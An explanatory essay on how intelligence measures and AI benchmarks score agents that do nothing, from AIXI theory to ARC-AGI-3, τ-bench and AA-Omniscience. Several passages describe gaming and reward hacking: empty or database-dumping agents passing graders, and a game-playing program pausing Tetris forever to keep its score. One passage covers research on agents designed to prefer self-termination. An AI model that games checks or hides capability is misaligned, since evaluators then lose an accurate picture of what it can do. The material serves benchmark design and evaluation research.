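Suppose there are only three environments, and in each the agent has one chance to press a button. Environment A has weight 1/2 and gives a reward of 1 for pressing. Environment B has weight 1/4 and gives a reward of 1 for not pressing. Environment C has weight 1/8 and gives a reward of 1 either way. Before choosing, the agent sees some examples of past rewards for pressing and not pressing, so a capable agent can work out which environment it is in.

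| Policy | Earns in A | Earns in B | Earns in C | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward maximiser | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| Always press | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.625 |
| Never press (do nothing) | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.375 |
| Reward minimiser | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.125 |

The reward minimiser acts to get as little reward as possible. It has to analyse the examples as carefully as the maximiser does and draws the same conclusions, but then does the opposite. Its score is a third of the do-nothing policy's, which ignores the examples. A brick resting on the button would score 0.625, five times the minimiser's score.

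The do-nothing policy scores 0.375 only because two of the environments happen to reward inaction. If A and B exchanged weights, the do-nothing policy would score 0.625 and the brick would score 0.375, though neither's ability would have changed. A capable agent with some unrelated goal might get either score. For example, an agent that wanted to save the button from wear would never press it, and would get the same score as a stone.

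Legg and Hutter describe the random agent as the least intelligent, "at least among those that are not actively trying to perform badly". This exception for reward minimisers covers many agents, because any agent that is good at getting reward has a counterpart that is equally good at avoiding it. The better the original is, the lower its counterpart scores.

### Scoring low on purpose

Leike and Hutter (2015) make the general point in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that a very low score on universal intelligence is just as hard to get as a very high one. They argue that if we subtract every reward from 1 before a reward minimiser sees it, the agent maximises the original reward. The subtraction is trivial, so the minimiser must already have had whatever skill the converted agent has.

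The lowest possible score therefore belongs to what Leike and Hutter call AIXI's "twin sister", which makes the same calculations as AIXI but chooses the action with the lowest expected reward. Even this agent cannot score exactly zero, because one of the computable environments is a "heaven" that always gives the full reward, whatever the agent does. Environment C has the same effect on the minimiser in the button example. A corresponding "hell", which never gives any reward, keeps AIXI from a perfect score of 1.

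Leike and Hutter's remark applies only to extreme scores, since even a stone gets a moderately low score. On a true-false test with twenty questions, a guesser will usually get about ten right. The chance of guessing all twenty wrong is one in 1,048,576, the same as guessing all twenty right, so an examiner who sees a score of zero should suspect that the candidate knew the answers.

Legg and Hutter used rewards from 0 to 1. On that scale, it is not obvious what a blind agent should score, or how far below that a score must fall to suggest skill. Alexander and Hutter (2021), in *Reward-Punishment Symmetric Universal Intelligence*, fix the blind agent's score at zero by letting rewards run from −1 to 1, with negative rewards serving as punishments. Each environment then has a mirror image in which every reward has the same size but the opposite sign.

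The zero point is right only if an environment and its mirror image have equal weight, which an arbitrary programming language does not guarantee. Alexander and Hutter show how to modify a language to guarantee this. Every program that describes an environment must begin with the keyword POS, which leaves the rewards as they are, or NEG, which reverses them. Changing the keyword turns a program for an environment into an equally long program for its mirror image. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, had already used the first bit of each program in this way, so that random agents would score zero on average.

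Alexander and Hutter prove that, with such a language, two agents have scores of equal size and opposite sign if one treats rewards exactly as the other treats punishments, and vice versa. AIXI's twin sister thus gets a large negative score. They expect some readers to object to negative intelligence, and reply that it makes perfect sense if intelligence means the ability to extract large rewards on average.

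We can repeat the calculation with the button, this time splitting each environment's weight equally between it and its mirror image. The maximiser earns 1 in A (now with weight 1/4) and 1 in B (1/8), and loses nothing in their mirror images, where it avoids the punished choice. C and its mirror image cancel out, so the maximiser scores 0.375. The minimiser earns nothing in A and B and takes the punishment in both mirror images, so it scores −0.375. The do-nothing policy gains 1/8 in B, loses 1/8 in B's mirror image, and scores 0. The brick also scores 0, because it loses in A's mirror image what it gains in A. On the new scale, the two blind policies have the same score, with one skilful agent above them and the other below.

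Punishments also give a reward-seeking agent a reason to stop. In Alexander and Hutter's example, a player should never leave a slot machine that always pays between 0 and 1 dollars, but should immediately leave one that always pays between −1 and 0. Subtracting a dollar from every payment doesn't change which lever is best, but it makes leaving better than pulling any of them. A tester would therefore need to know where zero lies on the agent's own scale before calling its decision to end the interaction a failure.

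### Ignoring the sign

Alexander and Hutter consider measuring capability by the size of an agent's score and ignoring its sign, which would make sense if a large negative score takes as much skill as a large positive one. They note that this would fit better with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. The tester would assume that an agent with a negative score wanted punishment. They compare such an agent to someone who gets every answer wrong on a true-false IQ test, and quote Plato's Socrates, who says that an ignorant person trying to lie may tell the truth by accident, whereas a wise one can lie consistently. They don't call either version better. The signed score measures performance, and the unsigned score measures how consistently an agent can push reward to one extreme or the other.

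The unsigned score is the better guide to capability because it requires a weaker assumption about motive, namely that the agent wants either as much reward as possible or as little. A reward minimiser would also be as useful as a maximiser to an owner who knew what it was, since the owner could reverse the rewards. But it may be difficult to tell which kind of agent one has. Alexander and Hutter describe a symmetric language for which no program can work out the sign of every agent's score. Such a program could solve the halting problem, which is to determine whether any given program will ever stop, and Turing proved that no program can do this. They leave open whether such a program exists for some other symmetric language.

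A highly skilled agent can also score zero. Alexander and Hutter imagine an agent that flips a coin at the start of each interaction, then maximises reward throughout the interaction if the coin lands heads and minimises it if the coin lands tails. Half of its interactions go extremely well and half extremely badly, so its average score is zero. They argued this informally, but Alexander, Quarel and colleagues later proved in *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) that when an agent picks at random which of several other agents to act as, its score is the weighted average of theirs. An even mixture of AIXI and its twin sister therefore scores zero, like the brick.

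A tester could tell the two apart by looking at the separate results. On a true-false test with twenty questions, the coin-flipping agent gets either twenty right or none, while a guesser usually gets about ten. Both average ten over many tests. The spread of the results is evidence of skill, but a weighted average discards it, whether or not one keeps the average's sign.

### A score of exactly zero

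Alexander and Hutter's result implies that an agent that ignores rewards scores zero. Such an agent behaves the same way when all the rewards change sign, so it is its own opposite. Since opposites have scores of equal size and opposite sign, its score must equal its own negative, which is possible only if the score is zero.

Alexander and Hutter count this in favour of symmetric languages, and they are right about bricks and stones. An agent that blindly repeats one action will be lucky in some environments, and this luck should not count as intelligence. But the proof applies to any agent whose actions don't depend on reward, however well it pursues some other goal.

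Such agents can be as sophisticated as AIXI. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) extends AIXI to many utility functions other than the sum of rewards, and allows for environments that send only observations and no rewards. An agent of this kind might plan as far ahead as AIXI while caring only about how many blue objects it sees. If it disregards the reward signal, its universal intelligence on a symmetric scale is exactly zero. The meditating superintelligence also scores zero if no reward or punishment would ever make it move. Ignoring the sign of the score does not raise either agent's score above zero.

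In practice, an indifferent agent might use rewards as clues. If rewards tended to arrive just before blue objects appeared, the agent would learn to seek rewards, and its score could rise above zero. The score could fall below zero if rewards tended to arrive just before blue objects disappeared, because the agent would learn to avoid rewards. The score would therefore depend heavily on how closely the agent's goal happened to match the tester's rule for giving rewards. A tester who knew that the agent wanted blue objects could make them appear only after a correct answer, giving the agent a reason to solve the puzzle.

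## What practical tests record when an agent does nothing

Nobody can add up an agent's rewards over every computable environment, so a tester has to pick a sample of tasks, set a time limit and decide what to record when the agent does nothing. Depending on those choices, the same inactive agent can get the lowest possible score, pass more than a third of the tasks or beat most of the leading models.

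### Environments written at random

Legg and Veness turned universal intelligence into a test that a computer can run, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient (AIQ). They generated environments as programs in BF, a programming language with eight instructions, by choosing random symbols until the end-of-program symbol came up. This method produces short programs more often than long ones, so simple environments get more weight without anyone having to calculate their description complexity. Legg and Veness discarded programs that ran for too long and those that lacked an instruction to read the agent's actions or to write a result. An agent's AIQ is its average reward over the remaining programs.

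With 100,000 cycles per environment, the agents ranked in the expected order. An agent acting at random scored zero, a program that tracked only the average reward of each action did better, and MC-AIXI, a practical approximation of AIXI, scored highest. In shorter runs MC-AIXI lost its lead, apparently because it was slow to learn, so those runs alone would have underrated it.

An agent in the AIQ test must send a symbol in every cycle, so the closest it can come to doing nothing is to send the same symbol every time. Legg and Veness ran each environment program twice, the second time with the sign of every reward reversed. For an agent that ignores rewards, as this one does, the rewards from the two runs cancel, so its AIQ is zero, apart from chance.

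### A test that adjusts to the agent

In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) had already objected to sampling environments by simplicity alone. They estimated that the sixteen or so simplest environments would carry about 95 per cent of the weight, and many simple environments give the same reward whatever the agent does. They therefore admitted only environments in which the agent can at every point still affect its total reward. They also required environments to be balanced, meaning that rewards run from −1 to 1 and an agent acting at random has an expected total of zero.

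The "anytime" test starts with the simplest environments and a time allowance of one microsecond. After each environment, the allowance grows by half, and the complexity level rises or falls with the agent's average reward. For example, an agent at level 10 moves to level 12 if it averages 0.4 and to level 8 if it averages −0.4. The score is the average over all environments so far, so the tester can stop at any moment and still have an estimate.

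A person cannot press a button within a microsecond and so scores zero at first. After 35 rounds, which take about three seconds in total, the time allowed per round exceeds one second and a person can begin to score. Until the time allowed is long enough for an agent to act, a slow agent has the same record as a stone. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe suggest then running a version that counts actions instead of seconds. An agent that does badly in the timed version and well in the untimed one is slow but intelligent. The untimed version would not help with an agent that never acts, because it would never get past the first action.

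A balanced environment guarantees an average score of zero only for random behaviour. In one of their examples, a robot faces three cells, each with a button. One cell holds a white ball, one holds a black ball and one is empty. The robot earns 1 for pressing the button of the cell with the white ball, loses 1 for the black ball and gets 0 for the empty cell. The white ball is in the first cell half the time, and the black ball never is. A robot that always presses the first button therefore averages 1/2, while one that always presses the second or third averages −1/4. Pressing at random averages zero, so the environment counts as balanced, yet a brick resting on the first button would get half the maximum score. Removing that kind of luck requires a large sample of environments or a mirror image of each one.

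Hernández-Orallo and Dowe needed a separate rule for agents that stop. Without one, an agent could act at random until its average was positive and then rest, keeping an unearned good score. They therefore count only a fraction of the agent's actions, equal to the fraction of the allotted time that had passed when it last acted. If an agent takes 20 actions in the first 30 seconds of a one-minute test and then stops, only the first 10 count. If the test lasted twenty minutes, none would count and the score would be zero. The rule also helps a losing agent, which can bring a negative score back to zero by stopping.

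### Twenty people and a simple program

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave a simplified version of this test, without the adaptive part, to 20 students and staff of a university department. Each person moved a marker around a small network of cells. Two other figures, Good and Evil, left rewards and punishments in the cells they visited, and the player had to work out which was which. The seven exercises had three to nine cells and 20 to 80 moves each. The researchers also ran Q-learning, a standard program that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each action brings in each situation, on the same exercises.

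The people averaged 0.237 and the program 0.259, a difference well within what chance could produce. Staying put was always allowed, and a player that never moved could expect to score about zero, because Good and Evil followed the same pattern of movements from random starting cells. The test therefore distinguished both the people and the program from an agent that does nothing, but not from each other.

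Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was probably not general enough, rather than that Q-learning is as intelligent as a university lecturer. They suspected that the problem was the choice of environments, which favoured simple repeating patterns and gave no opportunity to use social skills or build on earlier knowledge. Legg and Veness also suspected that the patterns suited algorithms better than people. The comparison was also somewhat uneven, because the researchers had tuned the program beforehand by trying 400 combinations of settings.

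They assess the test against an earlier judgement about who is more intelligent. This is legitimate, just as it is legitimate to reject a thermometer that gives the same reading for ice and hot tea. But it works only because we know a great deal about people from outside the test. A tester has no such knowledge of an unfamiliar machine that keeps still, and so cannot tell whether the test or the machine is at fault.

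### Games without instructions

The best-known current test of this kind is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games published by the ARC Prize Foundation. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most a few keys, an undo button and the ability to select a cell (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. The player has to work out the rules and what counts as winning by trying things, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

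The score depends on how many actions a player takes compared with people who are also new to the game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them completed. The baseline for each level is roughly the median number of actions among the people who finished it. The designers divide this baseline by the number of actions the AI took and square the result, so an AI that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25 per cent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1 per cent. A player who takes fewer actions than the baseline can get up to 115 per cent. Each level is weighted by its number, so matching the baseline on only the first three levels of a five-level game gives (1 + 2 + 3)/15, or 40 per cent.

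An unfinished level scores zero. The picture changes only when the player acts, so a player that never moves stays at the opening screen and gets zero for the whole test, even if it is reasoning, because reasoning does not count as an action. A player that tries hard and fails can also get zero, since the official test ends a level once the AI has used five times the human number of actions. The record of moves shows the difference between these two players, even though their scores are the same.

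The designers also made it hard to score by luck. They generally accepted a level only if random play would solve it at most once in 10,000 attempts, but they were more lenient with introductory levels. For example, random play wins the first level of one game once in 355 attempts.

When the test came out in March 2026, the best model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5 per cent, barely more than a player that never moved. By November the strongest models were scoring at or near the maximum. ARC Prize's *Results* lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72. Some smaller models released that autumn still score near zero, including Inkling 2 Small at 2.55 per cent and Mercury 3 Preview at 0.17.

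Some of the early zeros resulted as much from the test conditions as from the models. On a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0 per cent by itself and 97.1 per cent with a harness, software that stands between a model and its task. On another game it scored 0.0 per cent with or without the harness. Researchers had designed that harness with some of the games in mind, so part of the credit for the 97.1 per cent belongs to them. ARC Prize's later *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model, at its highest effort setting, scored 62.7 per cent when it could keep only its own notes between turns and 98.6 per cent when the harness also preserved its reasoning. This second harness gave no hints about the games, so the lower score had understated what the model could do.

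ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can discover a goal, but it does not let the player choose one. The official instructions to the models include the sentence "Your goal is to win." The human players also had a motive, since they received $115 for a 90-minute session and another $5 for each game they completed. A high score therefore shows that a model can work out what the designers count as winning and achieve it. A model that understood a game perfectly but chose to do nothing would still score zero.

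### Passing by leaving everything unchanged

In other tests, doing nothing is sometimes the correct outcome. τ-bench has an AI agent act as a customer service clerk for an airline or a shop. The agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up records and changes them where the company's rules allow. It passes if the database ends up in the expected state, a criterion that *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) describes as rigorous and deterministic.

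Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, found that an agent that returns empty responses passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks and 6 per cent of the shop tasks. It passes because some customers deliberately ask for something impossible, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. A good clerk looks up the ticket, sees that the rules forbid the change and refuses. The database then stays unchanged, as it would if the clerk had never read the request.

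An agent built on GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model of 2024, passed 35 per cent of the airline tasks, fewer than the empty agent. Several stronger models did no better in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which ran 14 models on 50 airline tasks. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 54 per cent, but GPT-5 at medium effort passed 30 per cent, OpenAI's o3 20 per cent and DeepSeek R1 10 per cent.

These models were obviously not less capable than an agent that does nothing. They tried to help, and a wrong change to the database fails a task that inaction would have passed. Suppose that 19 of those 50 tasks were impossible, which would match the 38 per cent. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 27 tasks. If it handled all the impossible ones correctly, it solved 8 of the 31 possible ones, or 26 per cent. If it got all the impossible ones wrong, it solved 27 of the 31, or 87 per cent. The same total could therefore come from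 an agent that follows the rules but solves few of the possible tasks, or from one that solves most of them but breaks the rules whenever a customer asks.

Zhu and colleagues classify this as a failure of task validity, the requirement that an agent can solve a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. They found a similar flaw in WebArena, a test of using websites, where an AI judge accepts an empty reply as correct for tasks that have no answer. The impossible tasks are still worth keeping, because an agent that cannot refuse a request is a danger to the airline. Testers could pair each one with a nearly identical request that the rules allow, and give credit only if the agent handles both correctly, so that an agent that did nothing would fail every pair.

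### When the right answer is no answer

A test of factual knowledge can openly reward restraint. In *AA-Omniscience*, published by the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) gave language models 6,000 difficult questions and told them to answer only if they were confident. A correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses one, and a partly correct answer or an abstention scores zero. The firm divides the total by the number of questions and multiplies by 100 to give an index from −100 to 100.

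Under these rules, if a model's estimated probability of being right is p, its expected score from answering is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1, which is positive only when p is above one half. In the first results, GPT-5 at high effort answered 39 per cent of the questions correctly and about 49 per cent incorrectly, so it scored about −10. Claude 4.1 Opus answered only 36 per cent correctly but abstained more often and had the best score, 4.8.

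Only three of the 36 models scored above zero, so a model that abstained from every question would have come fourth, as Jackson and colleagues point out. They call this a limitation of the index but a rare case in practice, since even the most cautious model attempted 42 per cent of the questions. That is reassuring about today's models, which their developers have trained to answer, but the index could still be misleading for a machine that has a reason to stay silent or no reason to answer.

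Artificial Analysis also publishes a "hallucination rate", which is the number of wrong answers as a share of all wrong answers, partly right answers and abstentions. Jackson and colleagues reported rates of 81 per cent for GPT-5 at high effort, 64 per cent for xAI's Grok 4 and 26 per cent for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Haiku had the lowest rate of the three even though it answered only 16 per cent of the questions correctly, against 39 per cent for each of the other two.

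A low rate is valuable in a model that also answers many questions correctly, because users can trust the answers it gives. But the rate alone favours silence even more than the index does, since a machine that never answers has a perfect rate of zero. Abstaining shows judgement only if the agent also answers when it has the knowledge to do so. An agent that always abstains may have no knowledge, or it may wrongly estimate that its chances of being right are always below one half, and its score is the same either way.

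### Publishing two baselines

To expose most of these problems, anyone who publishes a test result should also publish the scores of an agent that does nothing and one that acts at random. Zhu and colleagues' checklist for test designers already calls for suitable baseline comparisons, but none of the ten benchmarks they assessed met all of its reporting standards.

| Test | Agent that never acts | Agent that acts at random |
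|---|---|---|
| AIQ | 0, if it repeats one symbol | 0 |
| Anytime test | 0 | 0 |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 0% | Close to 0% |
| τ-bench airline | 38% | Between 0% and about 38% |
| AA-Omniscience index | 0, fourth of 36 in 2025 | Close to −100 |

The random scores for the last two tests are estimates from the scoring rules. Random answers to questions about exact names, dates and figures are almost always wrong. An agent acting randomly as an airline clerk fails whenever it makes an unwanted change. If all its commands are invalid, however, the database stays unchanged and the agent passes the impossible tasks. Testers should therefore state exactly what their random agent does.

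Both baselines are necessary because they detect different flaws. The random agent's score shows how well an agent can do by luck, and the motionless agent's score shows how much credit a test gives for doing nothing. Where the two scores are far apart, as on AA-Omniscience, caution alone can move an agent a long way up the ranking. Neither baseline catches every mindless strategy. On τ-bench, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could pass a few more tasks by printing the entire database, because the grader only checked whether the right text appeared somewhere in the reply.

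It is most useful to compare an agent with the do-nothing agent task by task. An agent that passes 38 per cent of the airline tasks may have handled some possible requests well and some impossible ones badly, in which case it was clearly acting. If it passes exactly the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes, its results are no evidence of ability, and the tester has to read the transcripts to find out whether it refused every customer or never replied.

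## Why a capable agent may do nothing

A capable agent that is not hiding its ability may still do nothing because it is satisfied or because its beliefs give it reason not to act. It may also look idle while it is working something out.

### A goal that inaction satisfies

In 2013 the computer scientist Tom Murphy published a program that learns to play games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console, without being told the rules or what counts as winning. It starts from a recording of a person playing and looks for numbers in the console's memory that tend to go up, such as the score or the character's position. It then tries many sequences of button presses on a simulated console, some lasting 800 frames (about 13 seconds), and picks those that make the numbers rise.

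The program played *Super Mario Bros.* well and *Tetris* very badly. In *Tetris*, falling blocks pile up unless the player arranges them into complete rows, which then disappear. Placing a block earns a few points immediately, which may be why the program stacked blocks carelessly and never completed a row. When the pile was so high that the next block would end the game, the program paused the game and never unpaused it.

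The pause fits the program's objective. Losing would presumably have reset the score and other numbers, whereas pausing preserved them. Some numbers, such as the position in the background music, probably kept rising. During development, Murphy had already seen the program fill all its plans with the instruction to press no buttons, because the console's internal counters rose while it waited. He had to limit how heavily the program could favour that instruction.

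Pausing was probably the *Tetris* program's best remaining move by its own measure, and the timing suggests that it had predicted the loss. A disconnected controller also sends no input, but it does so from the start. An observer couldn't tell the two apart from the paused screen alone, but watching the whole game would show that the program could look ahead, even though it played very badly.

An agent may even prefer to stop for good. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies an ideal agent that knows exactly how its environment works and always takes the action with the highest expected reward. It defines death as the point at which the environment stops sending observations and rewards, which leaves the agent's policy with nothing to respond to. If the probabilities of all possible next observations add up to only 0.9, the missing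 0.1 is the probability of death.

A dead agent collects no more rewards. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent that maximises reward therefore treats death exactly like a state that it can never leave and where every reward is 0. Whether it tries to avoid that state depends on the rewards it can get by staying alive. Suppose the agent can work for an average reward of 0.8, rest for an average of 0.3, or jump off a cliff, which is worth 0. It will work. Now subtract 1 from every reward it gets while alive, so that working is worth −0.2 and resting −0.7. Working is still better than resting, but jumping is still worth 0, so it is now the best choice.

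Stepping off the cliff is like leaving a slot machine whose payments are all negative. A dead agent receives no further rewards, positive or negative, so death is worth 0. Martin and colleagues prove in general that an agent whose rewards are never negative avoids any action that would certainly kill it at once, provided that some other action is worth more than 0. They also prove that an agent whose rewards are all negative takes such an action whenever one is available. Changing the reward range from [0, 1] to [−1, 0] therefore makes death the best possible outcome instead of the worst.

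Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest making an agent prefer its own end, as a safety device. Such an agent would destroy itself once it was competent enough to do so, before it became dangerously intelligent. They acknowledge that the agent would itself be a risk, and that giving it a safe way to end itself would be a significant design challenge. A weak version of the agent would still be working after a strong one had stopped, which reverses the usual relation between activity and ability. A tester who found no agent left in the stopped machine would therefore be wrong to conclude that it had never contained a capable one.

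### What AIXI believes and how it decides

The agent in these proofs knows its environment. AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, has to learn about its environment from experience, so it can also be idle because of what it believes. Its starting weights need not be the usual ones based on simplicity. They can form any universal prior, which means that every computable environment gets some positive weight. After each observation AIXI increases the weight of the environments that predicted it well and reduces the weight of those that predicted it badly, following the usual rule of probability theory (Bayes' rule). It then works out how much reward each possible action would lead to in each environment, assuming that it continues with the best plan it can find, and averages the results:

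value of action a after history h = Σ w(ν | h) × V(ν, h, a)

Here ν is an environment, w(ν | h) is its weight after the history h, and V(ν, h, a) is the average future reward in that environment if the agent now takes action a and then continues with its plan. Later rewards count for less, and the values lie between 0 and 1. AIXI takes the action with the highest value. AIXI is useful for finding which failures would remain even if an agent reasoned perfectly.

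One such failure concerns dangers that AIXI has never tested. Suppose AIXI gives equal weight to a safe world and to one where every step carries a 10 per cent risk of death. The chance of surviving ten steps in the risky world is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent, so an agent that survives them will lower the weight of the risky world from 50 to 26 per cent. Martin and colleagues point out that this happens even if the risky world is the real one, because the agent can never observe its own death.

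The case is different if the danger is a cliff that AIXI avoids. While AIXI stays away, it would observe exactly the same things whether the cliff was deadly or harmless, so the relative weights of the two hypotheses never change. AIXI could avoid a harmless cliff for ever without learning that it was safe.

### The dogmatic prior

Leike and Hutter showed that a belief of this kind can make AIXI follow almost any policy, including doing nothing. They start from an ordinary universal prior and add an environment, ν. As long as the agent follows a chosen policy, ν behaves exactly as the ordinary prior predicts. If the agent ever deviates, ν sends it to "hell", where every reward is 0 for ever. The new prior gives a weight of 1/2 to ν and a weight of ε/2 to all the ordinary environments together, where ε is a small number we choose. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior because the threat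 of hell makes the agent conform to an arbitrary doctrine.

The dogmatic prior is still universal, since it gives every computable environment some weight. The weights don't have to add up to 1, and only their ratio affects the agent's choices. With ε = 0.01, the ratio is 100 to 1, so the agent is about 99 per cent convinced that it lives in the punishing world. Suppose the chosen policy is to do nothing, and the agent expects this to earn an average reward of 0.02.

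| What the world might be | Relative weight | Value of doing nothing | Most that acting could be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punishing world | 0.9901 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Ordinary environments | 0.0099 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Weighted average | | 0.02 | 0.0099 |

Doing nothing has the same value in both rows, because the punishing world behaves like the ordinary environments until the agent acts. Acting is worth at most 0.0099, even if it would earn the maximum reward of 1 in every ordinary environment, so the agent does nothing.

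The agent also never discovers its mistake. While it does nothing, both rows of the table predict the same observations, so the ratio is still 100 to 1 after a million steps. A single move followed by any reward above 0 would rule out the punishing world, but the agent considers that move too dangerous to try.

The agent will act only if the expected reward for doing nothing falls low enough. Suppose that reward dropped to 0.005, and the agent expected acting to earn 0.8 in the ordinary environments. Acting would then be worth 0.8 × 0.0099, or about 0.008, so the agent would move. Leike and Hutter's theorem therefore guarantees that the agent follows the chosen policy only while that policy is worth more than ε. But ε can be as small as we like, so even a tiny reward for inaction can be enough to keep the agent still.

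For any computable policy, there is a universal prior with which AIXI earns almost the same reward as that policy in every environment. Some versions of AIXI therefore score within ε of the lowest possible universal intelligence, as measured with an ordinary prior. The examiner also needs a prior to decide how much each environment counts, and can use the dogmatic prior. The highest-scoring agent is then AIXI with the same prior, which does nothing for so long that the rewards after its first move hardly count. So for some universal prior, a policy of always doing nothing scores within ε of the most intelligent policy.

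The earlier example with three environments and a button showed that the do-nothing policy's score depends on the weights. Leike and Hutter's result is much stronger, since it covers every computable environment and brings the policy as close to the best score as we like. The symmetric languages that Alexander and Hutter proposed would limit this effect, because the do-nothing policy always scores 0 with them. It could then come within ε of the best score only if the best score were at most ε.

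Leike and Hutter also describe an agent that has no reason to move because it believes that its actions make no difference. They assume that the agent has a fixed lifetime and two possible actions, such as pressing a button and leaving it alone, and that every program describing an environment begins with a string of hidden bits, one for each step. If the bit for a step is 1, the environment swaps the two actions in that step. All strings are equally likely, so both actions have the same expected result at every step. Every policy is then optimal, and what the agent does depends only on how its designers told it to break ties. If they told it to leave the button alone, it will do nothing.

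The dogmatic result also holds without the environment ν, which imitates a mixture of all the others. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adapts the proof to sets of environments that do not contain such a mixture. The adapted proof gives each environment a twin that behaves identically until the agent deviates from the policy, then sends the agent to hell. The twin gets much more weight than the original. Leike and Hutter note that other Bayesian agents are vulnerable too. The result does not hold for a class of environments in which the agent can recover from any mistake, provided that it plans far enough ahead.

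### Three ways to get the agent moving

An agent with a dogmatic prior can reason well and still do nothing. The LessWrong post *responses to all criticisms of aixi* argues that declining to explore is reasonable when exploration seems too risky. Anyone who was 99 per cent sure that a step would ruin them for ever, and had little to gain from it, would stay put. Any fault lies in the prior, so the proposed remedies either change the prior or supply the evidence that the agent will not collect for itself.

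The most direct remedy is to find a natural programming language, which would not give the punishing world such an inflated weight. Leike and Hutter report that Müller tried to do this in 2010. He assigned each language a probability based on how easily other languages can simulate it, and looked for a set of probabilities that this procedure would leave unchanged. He found that no such set exists.

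We could make the weaker demand that the agent's language be easy to translate to and from some standard language. Leike and Hutter object that we would then have to choose the standard language, which is the same problem again. Judging by their own figures, the demand would also do little to exclude a prior that favours inaction. With ε = 0.01, a program written in the standard language needs only 7 extra bits to run in the dogmatic one. A translation in the other direction has to include a description of the chosen policy, but "do nothing" is about the shortest policy to describe.

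Designers could instead force the agent to explore. Leike and Hutter discuss BayesExp, an agent that adds exploratory actions to the usual calculation. Averaged over time, its performance approaches the best possible in any computable environment, whatever language its designers chose. To achieve this, it has to take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. The guarantee is also limited because the best possible performance is always relative to the agent's current situation. An agent trapped in an inescapable pit can meet this standard by doing as well as is possible inside the pit.

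Thompson sampling is a gentler form of exploration. The agent picks one possible world at random, with probabilities that match its beliefs, and acts for a while as if that world were real. In the example above, the agent would pick an ordinary environment about once in 101 draws. It would have a 95 per cent chance of doing so within 300 draws, and it might then move and discover that nothing terrible happens. But an agent using the same procedure would sooner or later step off a real cliff if it assigned even a small probability to the cliff being harmless.

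*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) discusses Thompson sampling as a remedy but calls safe exploration an open problem. It also shows that dogmatic beliefs can take a subtler form in an agent that regards itself as part of its world. Such an agent may believe that its own decision to move would be strong evidence that it has always lived in a low-reward universe, even if it doesn't believe that anything will punish it for moving. For any policy that doesn't involve chance, some beliefs of this kind would make it the agent's best choice.

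The third remedy is to supervise the agent while it learns. *responses to all criticisms of aixi* points out that AIXI can correct its misconceptions if people give it a suitable history of interactions. Suppose trainers take over the agent's controls, press the button a few times and let the agent see the rewards. In the punishing world, every reward after the first press is 0, so a single later reward of 0.5 rules that world out.

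This works for the punishing world in the example, but there are infinitely many other punishing worlds. One of them might punish only the first move the agent makes after the trainers leave, and no amount of training data could refute that. The trainers can remove every false belief that conflicts with their data, but they still need a prior that gives little weight to the remaining false beliefs.

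The trainers could also stay available, so that the agent doesn't have to choose between doing nothing and taking a risk. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) describes an ideal agent with a mentor who can choose actions on its behalf. The agent makes a pessimistic estimate of how much reward it could get on its own. It lets the mentor choose if the mentor seems likely to get clearly more than this estimate, or if the estimate is 0. In the long run the agent does at least about as well as the mentor, and its designers can make it very unlikely to cause certain kinds of event that have never happened before. How much this helps with inactivity depends on the mentor, since an agent with an idle mentor could do as well as the mentor by being idle too.

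### Stillness that buys time

Murphy's program also used the pause button in *Bubble Bobble*, a game in which small dinosaurs trap monsters in bubbles. On its last life, when things looked bad, it paused for about a thousand frames while it tested random sequences of button presses. When it found a good one, it unpaused the game and killed three monsters. During the pause, the screen was as still as it had been in *Tetris*, even though the program was searching for a way to continue.

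A more thoroughly studied example comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes around a warehouse until each is on a target square. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) examines a small neural network that learned the game by trial and error. The network has an internal memory that it updates at every step. It could move in four directions but had no action for standing still.

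Taufeeque and colleagues noticed that the network sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box. They suspected that it had learned to do this to gain time for computation. The network lost 0.1 points for every step but earned 10 points for finishing a level. A circle of four steps therefore loses 0.4 points, and it raises the expected score if it increases the chance of finishing by more than about 4 percentage points.

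The timing fitted this explanation. Most of the 13,702 circles the researchers recorded on medium-difficulty levels began within the first five steps, when a plan is most useful and a wrong push can still ruin the level. But a confused beginner might also wander at the start of a level, so they looked inside the network.

Researchers trained a probe, a simple statistical model, to predict from a network's internal activity where the network would push each box. The probe correctly predicted more than 90 per cent of box movements 50 steps ahead. When the researchers altered the activity that the probe was reading, they could often change where the network pushed the boxes, succeeding in about 82 per cent of cases in the most favourable test. The probe was therefore reading something that the network used to choose its moves, which the researchers call the network's plan.

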